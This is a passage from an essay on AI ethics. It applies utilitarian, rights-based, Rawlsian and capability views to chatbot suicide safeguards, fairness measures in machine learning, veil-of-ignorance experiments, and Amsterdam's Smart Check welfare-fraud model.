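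In 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by a further 39%. A study using more than 50,000 simulated conversations also found that chatbots were getting better at spotting suicide risk but still had significant gaps, according to International Business Times' *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (2026).

The approaches disagree about how much inconvenience a safeguard may cause. If extra warnings take a thousandth of a point a year from every user, a utilitarian will require them to prevent at least 229 deaths. Under limited aggregation, preventing one death is enough, because mild annoyance doesn't count against it. But safeguards can also cause harms serious enough to count on any of these views. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide turns away people who wanted to talk, and one that alerts others too readily may send police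 to someone's home.

A defender of side constraints would distinguish sharply between a chatbot that encourages a suicidal person to end their life and one that fails to find them help. On this view, no total benefit could justify deploying a system that the company knows will encourage suicide. Nozick's negative rights include no claim to be helped, but a company that invites people to confide in its product has arguably taken on a duty to respond with care. A Rawlsian would want the designers to start from the worst-off users, and a capability theorist would ask whether heavy users can still keep up friendships and get human care. OpenAI says it trains its models to encourage users to connect with other people.

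Compensation can support a family, but it can't make up for a death, and it is hard to decide whom to pay. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate by 3%, it would have caused about 2,300 of some 74,300 deaths among its users, and in most cases nobody could say which. A fund that paid every family would mostly pay families the company had not harmed, while a court that demanded proof would reject most of the families the company had harmed. Chat logs will make some cases much clearer than others. A utilitarian values liability mainly because it gives companies a reason to prevent more deaths. On a rights-based view, a company that kept a defective design and budgeted for the payments would wrong the people it continued to endanger.

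### Do users consent to the risk?

A company can fairly argue that an adult who gets bad advice about a recipe chose to use the chatbot and accepted its terms. That argument is much weaker for someone in a crisis, whose judgment may be impaired when the risk is greatest. Consent also depends on knowing what one is agreeing to, and if the states are right that OpenAI overstated the product's safety, users agreed to use a safer product than the one they got.

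Children can't give this consent themselves. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission, but parents who give it may be counting on the company's safeguards. An October 2026 report found that ChatGPT's safeguards against teenage suicide had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Some of the people at risk are not users. Whatever part ChatGPT played in the case of the man who killed his mother, he could not have consented on her behalf by accepting the terms.

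Consent is more convincing when people give it in advance, while they are well, for something specific. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets an adult name one trusted person for OpenAI to contact if its software and trained reviewers detect signs that the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. Because the user chooses the contact beforehand, OpenAI can avoid both leaving them alone and alerting somebody they fear. The feature protects only people who sign up, which excludes those with nobody to name.

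## Asking how the least advantaged fare

Users who have no trusted contact to name are usually too few to noticeably change an average, but a Rawlsian assessor would start with them. Among the options that respect equal liberties and fair opportunity, the assessor prefers the one under which the worst off do best.

### The veil of ignorance

Rawls derived this rule from a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the veil hides everything particular about them and their society, even how rich it is. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and that they will need primary goods whatever they turn out to want from life. Each acts like a trustee for one unknown person, trying to do well for that person without caring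 whether others do better. They compare theories from a fixed list two at a time, and their choice is final.

The veil hides people's existing desires so that those behind it, who know only the needs that everyone shares, can judge the society that produced those desires. If they knew everyone's desires, and many citizens of a segregated society wanted segregation to continue, a utilitarian would have to count those desires in favour of segregation.

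Rawls thought people in the original position would choose cautiously. Without probabilities, they cannot calculate an expected gain. They can see that under utilitarianism they might lose their basic freedoms or a decent income if that raised total welfare, whereas under Rawls's two principles they would not. They also care much less about rising above the level those principles secure than about falling below it. Rawls argued that in those circumstances it is rational to compare options by their worst results.

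This argument works better against plain utilitarianism than against a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises the average, because the minimum already rules out the disasters. In later work Rawls relied more on reciprocity. Nobody deserves to be born talented or rich, so people who start as equals have reason to accept an inequality only if those who end up with less also gain from it.

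Behind Harsanyi's thinner veil, the chooser knows everything about the society and its members except which member they will be. Having no reason to think otherwise, the chooser treats every identity as equally likely, which leads to average utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that judging options by their worst results leads to absurd decisions, such as turning down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls replied that he had never recommended maximin for ordinary choices, where people have some idea of the odds.

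Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, attributes the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi's assumption that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone expresses an ideal of impersonality, whereas Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity. The veil therefore cannot settle the question alone, because people have to decide which ideal it should represent.

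The veil also hides whether a harm falls on particular people or is assigned by lot, which people may care about. In *Original position arguments*, De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) prove that an argument from behind the veil can support a rule only if, roughly, the rule ignores which person gets what and in which circumstances. Suppose one system is certain to wrongly refuse 100 particular claimants, and another will wrongly refuse 100 drawn by lot. Many people would find the lottery fairer, but someone behind the veil, who could turn out to be any claimant, faces the same prospects under both.

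### Maximin and leximin in the benefits office

Under maximin, the assessor finds the lowest welfare for each option and chooses the option where that figure is highest. Leximin follows the same rule but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest figures, then the third-lowest, and so on until they differ.

If the benefits office compares its two groups, automation with human review wins because the small group averages 43, more than under any other option. Full automation would lose even if the large group had a million members. If the small group also scored 43 under the form-only system, the two options would tie under maximin. Human review would still win under leximin, because the large group scores 62 with it and 61 with the form-only system.

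However, some members of the small group are much worse off than its average. Suppose again that everyone who cannot claim unaided ends up at 10. Of the 1,500 people who could not claim through the online form, 300 are still at 10 with caseworkers, but the other 1,200 manage to claim and, if they are typical of the group, reach about 41.

| Option | Average, whole small group | Average, the 1,500 |
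|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 40 | about 35 |
| Full automation | 34 | 10 |
| Automation with human review | 43 | 10 |
| Form-only system with review | 42 | 10 |

Caseworkers are now clearly the best option, and the office would reach the same verdict under leximin without naming this group in advance. Applying maximin to individuals doesn't settle the choice, because the worst-off claimant scores 10 under every option. Leximin orders the claimants from worst off to best off and compares the options at each position in turn. The first 300 claimants score 10 under every option, but the 301st scores 10 under the online systems and more with caseworkers.

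Keeping the caseworkers would spare 1,200 people a loss of about 31 points each, or 37,000 in total, but everyone else would lose about 247,000 points compared with human review. The office may be able to avoid this choice by keeping its counter open alongside human review. If the 1,200 then did as well as other claimants in their group, the small group would average about 48 points, before accounting for the cost of the counter. A Rawlsian would insist on working out what that option would cost, because applying the difference principle requires checking whether any feasible arrangement would leave the least advantaged better off.

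Rawls defined the group more broadly. He suggested that the least advantaged might be unskilled workers, or everyone with less than half the median income, and he judged their prospects over a whole life. That gives the office some reason to go back to the average of 43. But once the office knows whom its form will exclude, it can hardly justify this to them by citing their group's average.

Rawls puts liberty before all of these comparisons. He counts the protections of the rule of law among the basic liberties, so full automation, which offers no hearing, may fail before anyone compares incomes. If privacy is also a basic liberty, and reading everyone's bank and health records infringes it, human review is ruled out too. The form-only system then does best on group averages, at 42.

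### What machine learning has borrowed

Computer scientists who cite Rawls have mostly kept his concern for the worst off and applied it to a model's errors. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out three things that a designer could minimise, where ℓᵢ is the loss that a model imposes on person *i*:

- the total loss, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ
- the largest loss that any one person suffers, max ℓᵢ
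- the largest average loss in any group

If loss measures harm, minimising the total is utilitarian. Worst-group methods instead minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest average. A designer using them would reject the revised model described earlier, which lowered the overall average error but raised the small group's. These methods still average within each group, so they can hide harm to people like the 1,500. The result also depends on which groups the designer checks, since a model can perform well on average for women and for Black people but badly for Black women.

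Minimising the largest individual loss removes the need for groups but makes the model very sensitive to unusual cases. The person it gets most wrong might simply have a typing error in their record. Rigobon offers a compromise with an adjustable setting, λ:

L = (1/λ) × log[(e^(λℓ₁) + e^(λℓ₂) + … + e^(λℓₙ)) ÷ n]

When λ is close to zero, L is close to the average loss, and as λ grows, L approaches the largest loss. Suppose one model imposes losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 on four people, and another imposes a loss of 3 on each. The first model has the lower total loss, and it also has the lower L until λ passes about 0.55.

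Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, look at benefits instead of errors. They ask how well a cautious person would expect to do if equally likely to be anyone the model judges. To represent caution, they raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1, so that a gain counts for less the more someone already has. Developers then train the model to be as accurate as possible while keeping the average of these figures above a chosen minimum. The method is Harsanyi's calculation with caution added, despite the paper's Rawlsian title.

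Most of Rawls's theory is missing from these methods. Rigobon acknowledges assuming that equal liberties and fair opportunity are already in place. Fair opportunity means that children with the same talents and motivation have the same prospects, however poor their parents. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that when a model ranks job applicants, it is too late to give them the chances they missed. Researchers instead require equal success rates or equal error rates across groups, assuming that talent and motivation are equally common in each. This may change who gets the job, but it doesn't give applicants the training they missed.

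Error rates are also a poor substitute for primary goods, because the people a model gets wrong most often could be rich. They don't show how one decision affects the next, either. A borrower with a bad credit score who gets a loan at a very high interest rate is more likely to default, which lowers the score further.

Equalising the wrong rate can hurt the people it should help. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, cites research in which equal approval rates led lenders to offer a disadvantaged group more loans that its members could not repay. Buijsman would instead identify the most vulnerable group, then choose the fairness measure that affects it most, which in lending might be the rate of unaffordable loans. This is closer to Rawls, but it still judges one system at a time, while Rawls was concerned with the combined effect of all of a society's institutions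 on people.

### Whether the principles cover a single deployment

Rawls applied his two principles to the basic structure of society, not to every decision made within it. Universities do not have to choose their students, or churches their clergy, in whatever way most benefits the poor. If the constitution, the economy and the tax system are fair as a whole, people and firms may pursue their own aims within the rules.

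Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI now helps to form the basic structure of society. Gabriel describes institutions as people and technology interacting. A model that advises on parole, benefits or credit changes how the institution treats people, so it is part of the institution. Gabriel argues that Rawls's two reasons for regulating institutions both apply to such models.

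One reason is what Rawls called background justice. Many separate bargains, each fair, can add up to so much inequality that poor people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions must counteract this, and credit and insurance models now help determine how people's past choices affect their future options. The other reason is that these institutions profoundly affect people's lives. A model can help decide whether someone keeps their food aid or leaves prison.

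If Gabriel is right, a deployer in these areas has to justify the system publicly by more than a private goal such as profit, test it beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language. The worst off must also do as well under the system as they could under any alternative design, not just better than before. Gabriel also argues that a government cannot always make up for a bad system later by giving poor people money, since money may not restore the self-respect they lost because of it. He thinks privacy may now belong on the list of basic liberties, which Rawls allowed to vary with a society's technology.

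A single firm would have difficulty following this. A bank cannot tell how its loan model affects the lifetime prospects of the country's poorest people, because many of them will never apply for a loan and their prospects also depend on wages, taxes and other banks. Judging each choice separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a freight company's software costs low-paid workers £1 million a year but adds £5 million to national income. If taxes and benefits pass £2 million of that to low-paid workers, they gain £1 million overall, even though the software alone made them worse off. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, adds that principles for a whole society are hard to connect to a particular injustice, such as the harm a policing model does to one community.

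Philosophers also disagree about where the basic structure ends. Some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, which excludes private companies, while others include any institution with profound effects on people's lives. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, notes that Rawls's statements partly contradict each other. Westerstrand applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI, which seems too broad, since it would include a bakery that uses AI to order flour. Gabriel finds the case for applying them inconclusive for systems outside the main social and economic institutions, though whoever deploys these systems must still avoid undermining just institutions.

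The benefits office belongs to the basic structure on either account, because it is a public body with legal powers and decides whether poor people have an income. A loan model that one bank out of fifty uses probably does not, since a rejected customer can go elsewhere. The case for including a credit score that nearly every lender relies on is much stronger, even if a private company produces it.

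### Asking people to choose from behind a veil

Gabriel also worked with Weidinger, McKee and others to test which principles people choose for an AI when they do not know their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for money, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would maximise the group's total harvest, which meant helping people who already had dense fields, or help those who were worst off. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

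The table shows how the veil changed the odds that a participant would choose to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise the share who chose to help them from 50% to 72%.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game in a virtual field | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
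| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The researchers then assigned each person a new field and asked what they would choose in another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now have earned more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now have earned more by switching, only about three in ten kept their principle, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil. This fits Rawls's prediction that people would still endorse his principles once the veil was lifted, although the extra round was hypothetical.

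The experiment was closer to Harsanyi's veil than to Rawls's, because chance assigned each participant one of four known positions. Harsanyi's rational chooser would have maximised the total harvest, since that gave the best expected return, but most participants behind the veil did not. Weidinger and colleagues attributed this more to fairness than to caution. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness to explain their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But people tend to describe helping the worst off as fair, so the explanation and the choice are hardly independent. Oddly, the veil also had an effect when participants knew that the others were bots, which cannot be treated unfairly.

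Weidinger's participants all lived in the UK, the largest harvest bonus was £1.50, and in most of the studies the other "people" were secretly bots. The biggest limitation is that participants could choose between only two principles. In an older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes, 34 groups of five students could also choose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum income or capping inequality. That experiment found support for combining a minimum with maximisation, which Weidinger's participants might also have preferred.

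Researchers have since begun testing AI models behind the veil of ignorance. NormCoRe adapts the student experiment for groups of AI agents, and *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) compares the judgments of people and language models. These tests cannot replace asking people, because the models will not have to live under the principles they choose.

Officials would have to imagine a claimant's position, and they may be bad at it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the United States and the UK whether a public servant or an AI program should decide benefit claims. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. In both countries, claimants were about six points less willing than others to accept the program, on a scale from 0 to 100.

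Some non-claimants had to answer as they thought claimants would. They overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 in the UK, where they earned extra for accurate guesses. Having claimed another benefit in the past made no clear difference. These errors are modest, but in both countries, officials who made them would be too ready to deploy. British claimants, however, guessed non-claimants' answers without any clear bias. Telling British participants that claimants could challenge a wrong refusal did not change their preferences, so the office should not assume that a review process will reassure people. Behind the veil, people have no reason to favour themselves, but they still don't know what someone else's life is like, so the office has to ask claimants.

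### A tiny gain at the bottom

Maximin can require large sacrifices for small gains. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin selects the first, so one person gets 0.02 more than under the second model and the other four get between 0.1 and 0.5 less. The people who lose may also be badly off. Suppose the benefits office could raise 300 claimants from 10 to 11 only by reducing everyone else to 12. Maximin would require this, although 9,700 other members of the poorer group would lose about 29 points each.

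Rawls thought such cases would seldom arise, because his principle compares broad classes under whole economic systems, and a system that improves prospects at the bottom will usually improve them for people just above it too. This is a fair defence of the difference principle as Rawls meant it, but not of applying maximin to individuals affected by one piece of software, whose prospects aren't linked in this way.

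Priority weighting avoids the problem because it still counts everybody else's welfare. Another solution is to guarantee a minimum and then maximise the average. Rawls came to accept a similar principle, which requires society to meet its citizens' basic needs and takes priority even over equal liberties. The office could guarantee every eligible person enough help to make a claim, then choose the system with the highest average. That would favour full automation again, unless the guarantee also included a hearing.

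### Levelling down

Critics of equality often object that it can justify making some people worse off without helping anyone, as the strictest parity rules sometimes do. Maximin never requires this, but it can permit it. If one system gives the small group 43 and the large group 62, and another gives the small group 43 and the large group 50, maximin ranks the two equally. Sen objected in 1970 that this violates the strong Pareto principle, under which an option is better if it benefits somebody and harms nobody.

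Leximin chooses the first system, and some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, have argued that Rawls's reasoning supports this version. But leximin lets the better off pull further ahead even when the worst off gain nothing, which fits poorly with the reciprocity that Rawls later emphasised. A wider gap might also damage poorer people's self-respect. If so, they are not equally well off under both systems, and the assessor should have scored their position differently under each.

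### An unjust starting point

Rawls worked out his principles for an ideal society whose members generally comply with just rules. Michelson reports that Fazelpour and Lipton see three dangers when AI designers reason this way. The designers may neglect injustices with a particular history, get little practical guidance, and fail to establish who is responsible for what. The philosopher Charles Mills argued more generally that a theory that begins with free and equal citizens is poorly suited to diagnosing institutions that grew out of racial domination.

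The benefits office could make this mistake. If its past caseworkers wrongly refused many people from one neighbourhood, a manager who asks only which new system is best for the worst off might never consider what the office now owes the people it refused.

A Rawlsian can reply that comparing the available options does not require a perfect society. Rawls also offered a looser version of his theory for societies that cannot yet give liberty strict priority. Under it, people share all primary goods equally unless an inequality benefits those with least. This helps an office choose its next system, but the office needs another principle to decide whom to compensate for its past decisions.

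### People outside the society

The people behind Rawls's veil choose principles for one self-contained society, whereas many AI systems have users and workers in dozens of countries. Westerstrand, who draws on Sen, considers this a serious difficulty. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls discussed how peoples with their own governments should treat each other, but he said little about a company that operates under many governments at once.

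Suppose the benefits office pays a contractor abroad to label scanned claim forms, and the contractor's workers are much poorer than any claimant. Rawls thought that everyone has human rights and that we must not harm innocent people anywhere, so the office could not ignore abuse of these workers. But the difference principle would give the office no reason to make them as well off as possible.

Some of Rawls's followers would apply the veil of ignorance to the whole world, since nobody chooses their country of birth any more than their parents' class. The least advantaged would then rarely be the office's own claimants, and an office meant to support people in one country would have to put people elsewhere first. The wider veil suits a chatbot company better, because its users live all over the world. The worst-off people affected by its product might be users in crisis whose language its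 safety tests never covered.

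## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: equal error rates and the position of the poor

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Its developers wanted each group of applicants to bear an equal share of the mistaken investigations. But nearly everyone the model assessed was poor, so equal shares would not show that the poor were better off.

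### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

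Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, writes that the benefits agency's model disproportionately singled out people without Dutch nationality, without a partner and with a family income under €20,000. The officials who checked the high-scoring claims knew that the model had rated the claims as risky but not why. Some later said they might have searched a parent's paperwork extra carefully for something to confirm the score.

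Amsterdam's officials knew this history and meant to do better. They consulted academics, hired the consultancy Deloitte, tested the model for bias, and gave journalists several versions of it.

### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted the Smart Check model to take over the first selection, flagging fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since catching errors early prevents overpayments that people would have to repay.

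The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which characteristics produced a score.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. Investigators had judged more than half of the past cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of claimants. The label was also partly subjective, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices along with their knowledge.

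### Choosing what to equalise

Lighthouse Reports compared four ways of measuring how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False flags, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

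The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise the third measure, so that the same proportion of each group would be investigated needlessly. It rejected the second because it measures the efficiency of the predictions, not the burden on vulnerable people.

Equal rates on the city's measure would still have left non-Dutch applicants at greater risk of a false flag. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. If the city had reduced false flags to 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

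### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before deploying such a system, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

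The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap in false flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

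In the live pilot, from spring to summer 2023, the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. It suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low, which the city could easily have corrected, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

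The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The accounts may disagree because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

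The pilot was also too small to establish whether the model was biased. Suppose half of the 408 flags were false and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% difference would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

### Why an equal burden is not the difference principle

When city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their representatives, council member Anke van der Vliet asked, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Rawls's difference principle requires an answer to the same question for the least advantaged, and a comparison between groups of applicants cannot provide one. Shifting false flags from migrants to Dutch nationals moves a burden from some poor people to others, while the €2.4 million would have gone to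 the public budget.

A model with equal error rates can also be worse for both groups, as with the stricter approval model described earlier. Under the city's standard, a model that wrongly flagged 12% of each group would rank above one that wrongly flagged 3% of one group and 5% of the other. If the models were otherwise alike, a Rawlsian would choose the second.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, offer a better defence of equal error rates, based on the harm that unaffordable loans do to poor borrowers. They want the rates to be low as well as equal. By the same reasoning, Amsterdam should have first considered the total harm that false flags did to applicants, then how that harm was distributed.

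Equal error rates still matter. A migrant whom the city investigates because of a biased model has a complaint about discrimination, whether or not the poor gain overall. Under Rawls's order of priority, an office also cannot excuse discrimination by pointing to a gain for the poor.

### What would have made the poor better off

Smart Check could have helped poor people by reducing needless investigations and preventing debts. Suppose the city receives 5,000 applications a year and caseworkers investigate 500, half of them needlessly. If a model flagged 400 for investigation, 160 of them wrongly, 90 fewer people would be investigated needlessly and, if the city's projection held, 125 would avoid debt collection.

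If the model instead flagged 800 people for investigation and was wrong about half, 150 more people than before would be investigated needlessly. This is closer to what Lighthouse Reports found in the pilot. Applicants as a class might still gain, since a debt can last for years and an investigation is usually shorter, but the case for this would be much weaker. It would also depend on the figure of 125, which the city projected before the pilot.

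A Rawlsian would then ask whether the city could prevent the same debts in a less harmful way. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to councillors from 2024, proposes three changes that don't require a model: reducing fines, shortening repayment periods for unintentional debts, and no longer treating people who make small mistakes as fraudsters. The city would like more freedom to make such changes, but it says that national law obliges municipalities to punish.

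The savings could also have gone back to claimants. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, so €2.4 million a year comes to roughly €69 each. The money might do more if spent on staff. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the project's budget could have paid for more people to contact residents personally.

### The Participation Council's objection

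The Participation Council called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens" and called the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, members also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

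At the 3% rate, a pilot of 1,582 applications would include about 47 frauds. Even if the model had caught every one, 361 of its 408 flags, or 88%, would have fallen on people who were not committing fraud. The city could fairly answer that it was also looking for mistakes, which can leave people in debt too. But a phone call might correct a mistake, which weakens the case for using fraud investigators. Under the proportionality test, the city would have to explain why a less intrusive measure would not be enough.

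Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. Van der Vliet answers that the council had always said the existing process discriminated too.

Berkers is right that caseworkers are the baseline, and that a model less biased than they are would have been an improvement in that respect. But the caseworkers' bias doesn't count in favour of a model that may only have redistributed the errors. Public preference may also be a reason to treat the two differently. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that in a survey by Dong and colleagues on AI in benefit decisions, many British participants preferred human caseworkers even to an AI that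 was equally fast and accurate.

The city had learned that its caseworkers were wrongly flagging some groups more often than others. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take training on prejudice. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### Was the city right to stop?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

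A utilitarian would ignore the money already spent and consider what another year might achieve. If that year cost €500,000 and had a one-in-four chance of producing a model that saved €2.4 million a year, the expected saving in the first year of use would be €600,000. This estimate omits the harm to applicants whom a faulty model would send to investigators. The city could have avoided most of that harm by returning to tests without consequences for applicants, as in the first trial. Ending the live pilot was therefore sensible on utilitarian grounds, but ending all research was harder to justify, especially if the city's more favourable evaluation is correct.

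The rights test is less favourable to continuing. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind the national welfare-fraud detection system SyRI because it breached the right to privacy. Çapkurt explains that the law did not establish which facts could justify calling someone a fraud risk, and that citizens did not learn that SyRI was processing their data, so they could not defend themselves. The ruling was limited to the circumstances of the case, as Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) stress in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, so it did not outlaw all such systems.

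Smart Check was much more open than SyRI. The city published a description of it, told applicants about it on the form and let them opt out, though nobody did. Staff checked each flag against a list of questions before passing it on. Çapkurt thinks the city had a legal basis for the profiling but finds it unclear whether applicants could learn why the model had picked them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, argued that the city had not shown a need for the model great enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

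That is a better reason for stopping than the city's stated reason, that it could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt points out that nobody ever can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Amnesty International (2023) also considers it almost impossible to build such systems free of bias, but concludes that governments should not use AI for decisions of this kind. Anyone who agrees with Amnesty would have stopped Smart Check before the pilot, however accurate it was.

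A Rawlsian's verdict depends on which account of the pilot is right. If investigations increased without finding more per case, applicants bore a greater burden for little in return, and the city was right to stop. If false flags fell, the model may have been better for the poor than the caseworkers were, and the city needs a further justification for returning to caseworkers, such as a plan to improve their work.

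A capability assessment would cover what applicants could not do during an investigation, such as pay the rent, which neither the bias tests nor the projected savings measured. It would also cover whether people could respond to the suspicion. Ceylan, a critic of the Dutch welfare system whom Kersing (2026) quotes, says benefits "seem like a trap you fall into." Ceylan wants citizens to be able to see everything the municipality knows about them, which ending the pilot did not make possible.

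Amsterdam does not plan to use AI to assess welfare applicants again, but other Dutch authorities still profile citizens. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) reports that the national standards body, NEN, published a practical guideline in June 2026 for judging whether a profiling algorithm is fair.

### Looking for people who do not claim

De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model would do more for the least advantaged than Smart Check could, because some of them receive no welfare and so wouldn't be affected by a fraud model. Its mistakes would usually be milder too, since a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

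Amsterdam already does something similar for its smaller poverty schemes. Since July 2022 it has used simple calculation rules to find low-income households that might qualify for support, as the Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* describes. The system covers about 124,000 people. If the city is unsure whether someone qualifies, it sends them a short application form, filled in with the details it already holds, to correct and sign. Since July 2025 another tool has picked out requests that qualify for relief from municipal taxes, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

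A utilitarian has good reason to favor using a model to find unclaimed benefits, since money usually does more good for people who have little. But this would cost the city money, so it could not have met Smart Check's aim of saving money. A city could also use models to look for both unclaimed benefits and errors, so the case for finding unclaimed benefits does not by itself show that looking for errors is wrong.

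A helpful purpose does not remove the privacy problem either. DIAfragma combines incomes, bank account numbers and family details. The city's entry in the register, last changed in September 2025, still listed its data protection assessment as a draft three years after the system came into use. People missing from the records get no letter, and those who have the least contact with the city may be the most likely to be missing. The city would also need a firm rule against passing the same files to fraud investigators, or people who need help might reasonably avoid answering its letters.

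## Asking what people become able to do

A letter from the city of Amsterdam about unclaimed support does little for someone who cannot read Dutch, or who is too afraid of the city to reply. Every household on the list gets the same letter, but only some can use it to get the money. To apply the capability approach, a deployer has to find out what each person can actually do with a benefit.

### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

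A capability is an opportunity to achieve a functioning, which is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, having a job or going on strike. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, compare someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Neither is eating, but the person who is fasting could eat at any time. Similarly, one person can leave a benefit unclaimed because they would rather live on savings, and another because they gave up at the login page, but the benefits office's records look the same for both.

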